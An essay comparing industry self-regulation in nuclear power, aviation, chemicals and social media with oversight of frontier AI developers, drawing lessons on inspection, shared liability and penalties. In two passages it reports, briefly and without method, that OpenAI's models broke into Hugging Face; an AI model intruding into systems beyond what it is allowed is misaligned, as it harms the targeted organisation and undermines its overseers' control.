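The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams of its own staff and engineers from other utilities to examine and rate each plant. Chief executives hear how their plants compare with others, which embarrasses those with the lowest ratings. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums. INPO keeps its reports from the public so that plant staff will speak openly. But if a company refuses to improve, INPO can share its assessment with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close the plant. By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had done this twice, and one of the cases ended in a shutdown.

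Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. US reactors also became much more reliable, producing about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 88% in 2000. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed to this, because the NRC tightened its own rules after the accident and utilities had a financial reason to prevent breakdowns. The utilities could also afford to be careful. Most were local monopolies that passed their costs on to customers, and none could lose customers to a rival that inspected its plants less thoroughly.

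Much of that protection disappeared around 2000, when several states opened their electricity markets to competition and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to compete on price. Some officials feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared the reactors that were sold with the rest. Safety did not get worse at the sold reactors, and on some measures it improved.

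Hausman's finding is the best evidence from these industries that companies can stay careful when their commercial incentives grow stronger. But the NRC kept its inspectors and its power to close plants throughout, so the finding is not evidence about voluntary oversight alone.

Even this system failed at times. In 2001 the NRC wanted the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio inspected for cracks by the end of the year, but its owner persuaded the agency to wait until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving a thin inner lining to hold in the coolant. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay in large part to save the company money. It lasted less than seven weeks, about as much time as an AI developer might hope to save by shortening a round of outside tests.

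### Boeing and delegated safety checks

Boeing's 737 MAX is a different kind of case, because a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to sell an airliner in the United States. But the FAA has long let manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking on its behalf. This saves the agency from hiring thousands of specialists, and American airlines built up an excellent safety record under the arrangement.

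Boeing stood to lose more money by being candid after Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in 2010. Boeing responded with the MAX and told airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need simulator training. According to a 2020 investigation by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots did need that training. Boeing therefore had a strong motive to play down MCAS, new software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed.

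MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. The House committee also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did work on the FAA's behalf said they had felt undue pressure.

The FAA could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash. It estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them only after the second crash, later than most other countries did. So the legal power to stop a product may not be enough if officials depend on the manufacturer to tell them how it works. That is a reason to worry about Anthropic's draft bill, which would let developers choose and pay their own evaluators.

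### Researchers' access to social media

Social media platforms offer the closest parallel to pre-release access, because they voluntarily let outsiders study their systems. In 2021 Twitter (now X) gave academic researchers free access to as many as 10 million posts a month. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 in a deal that left it with heavy debts, and in February 2023 Twitter announced an end to free access. Large-scale access then cost $42,000 a month or more. Twitter had a plausible commercial reason to charge, since its data had become more valuable, partly because AI developers wanted it to train their models.

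The effect on research was quick. In a 2023 survey that the Coalition for Independent Technology Research conducted for Reuters, researchers reported 30 canceled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms. Most of the researchers could no longer get the data.

Facebook's retreat was slower and probably had less to do with money. In 2016 it bought CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which posts were spreading, and offered it free to journalists and researchers. Journalists used it to publish daily lists of popular posts, often from right-wing commentators, which annoyed some of the company's executives. Facebook's parent, Meta, broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021 and closed the tool in August 2024. Meta said its new Content Library held more complete data, but researchers have to apply to use it and most news organizations do not qualify.

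The European Union has since made this voluntary access mandatory for the largest platforms. Its Digital Services Act requires them to give researchers access to public data, and since October 2025 approved researchers have also been able to request internal data about risks to society. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The law therefore has some force, but the first fine came almost three years after Twitter's announcement, and researchers can no longer study in real time what they missed in between.

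### Surveillance, threats and follow-through

These cases differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which features mattered. A study of many facilities under one law gives cleaner evidence. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, looked at US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 and asked when those that had committed to regulating themselves improved. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through.

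Close surveillance helps while an explicit threat does not, possibly because a threat attracts companies that only want to make it go away, and signing may be enough to do that. Regular inspections make it harder to sign and then do nothing. The finding does not contradict the evidence that companies pollute less where regulation seems likely, because a general expectation of regulation is different from a threat aimed at one company.

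The US government's approach to AI developers in 2026 was nearly the opposite of what Short and Toffel's results support. Officials made forceful threats, including a worldwide ban on two of Anthropic's models, but had no legal right to inspect anything before release. If AI companies behave like those industrial facilities, the promises they made that summer are among the least likely to last. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

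### Conditions that helped cooperation last

According to Andrew King, who co-wrote the first Responsible Care study, effective programs tend to share three features: pressure from government or campaigners, clear and impartial checks, and a forum for changing the rules (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). The industries above suggest two more: a failure at one company should hurt the others, and each company should have its own target that outsiders can measure.

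| | Companies share the damage | Who checks | Target for each company | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators | Yes, through liability and public opinion | Other operators, then the NRC | Yes | Higher premiums, closure |
| Chemical makers | Partly, through reputation | The company itself, later outside certifiers | No | Expulsion, unused in the 1990s |
| Carmakers' pledge | Only through the threat of a law | The Commission, using an official test | No | None |
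| Boeing | Very little | Boeing staff acting for the FAA | Yes, in law | Grounding |
| Social media data, before EU law | No | Nobody | No | None |
| Frontier AI, December 2026 | Partly | Institutes and evaluators, mostly by agreement | Mostly written by the company | Small in California, large in the EU |

AI developers share some of the damage from each other's accidents. Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and a disaster would probably bring strict laws for all of them. But no common insurance pool makes one developer pay for another's mistakes. Customers who lose confidence in one company can also switch to a rival, so an accident may help its competitors. Shared liability like the nuclear industry's would give developers a financial reason to report a careless rival.

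Independent checks on AI developers exist, but most depend on the developer's consent. The closest equivalent to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the European AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate models on the market. Peer inspection is harder to arrange among AI developers than among utilities, because an engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things worth billions of dollars. The two companies tested each other's public models in 2025, so a limited version is possible.

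Measurable targets are the condition that AI most clearly lacks. A carmaker's average emissions can be measured, and so can the hours a reactor spends out of service. AI safety frameworks instead rely on the companies' own judgments about whether a model gives "significant" help to someone building a weapon, and the state laws set no minimum for what a framework contains. Until somebody sets a minimum, outside auditors of AI companies may achieve as little as the certifiers of Responsible Care did.

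EU fines on AI developers can grow with the business, roughly as the car payments did, but the Commission has not yet fined a frontier developer for a safety failure. California's fines are trivial for the largest companies. US export controls are severe enough to frighten any developer, but they are a weaker incentive than they could be because there is no published standard for avoiding them.

The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution*, an early study of Responsible Care, notes that most companies' voluntary compliance may depend on forcing a minority of free riders to follow the code. AI's voluntary commitments had no way to force compliance in their first years. Z.ai missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework by more than a year without any known penalty, and the other signatories could see that.

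Developers do have places to negotiate new rules, including the Frontier Model Forum and the process that produced the EU's code of practice. This is the easiest condition to meet, because talking to each other requires very little of companies.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Frontier AI has about half a dozen leading developers, while King and Lenox's data covered roughly 1,500 chemical companies. Having so few developers should help oversight because they can all watch each other, and King and Lenox list the small number of operators among the reasons INPO did well. But each developer's choices also affect the others more. A small chemical maker could ignore the codes with little effect on the rest of the industry, whereas a leading AI developer that drops its safeguards may take customers from all the others within weeks.

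AI also changes much faster than any of these industries. Responsible Care took about 16 years to get from launch to mandatory certification, and the law that replaced the carmakers' pledge took full effect 17 years after the pledge was made. An AI developer with one major release every three months would put out more than 60 models in that time. Slow correction was tolerable for cars because a 2008 car was not very different from a 1998 one, but a safety rule for AI models could be out of date before anyone had measured whether it worked.

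Foreign competition is a bigger obstacle for AI than it was for nuclear power or cars. A nuclear plant in Ohio does not compete with one in France for customers. Carmakers faced foreign rivals, but the EU could apply its limit to every new car registered in Europe, wherever the manufacturer was based. Governments can regulate AI services sold in their markets in much the same way, but they have far less control over an open-weight model that a Chinese company has published. A strict national rule could therefore cost domestic developers more than a strict car standard cost European carmakers, at least for uses where the open model is good enough.

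The most serious difference is that some harms from AI may be irreversible. Bhopal, Three Mile Island and the two MAX crashes all led to reforms, and in the last two cases officials could close a plant or ground a fleet while they investigated. Nobody can recall a model once its weights have been stolen or published, and the AI industry can learn from its first disaster only if it survives.

An accident that frightens an industry without killing anyone is especially valuable. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island caused no known deaths, but by the end of that year the utilities had founded an institute that later inspected plants, rated them and reported the worst performers to a regulator. The attack on Hugging Face also hurt nobody, and about two months later leading American developers signed a White House accord that included no penalties.
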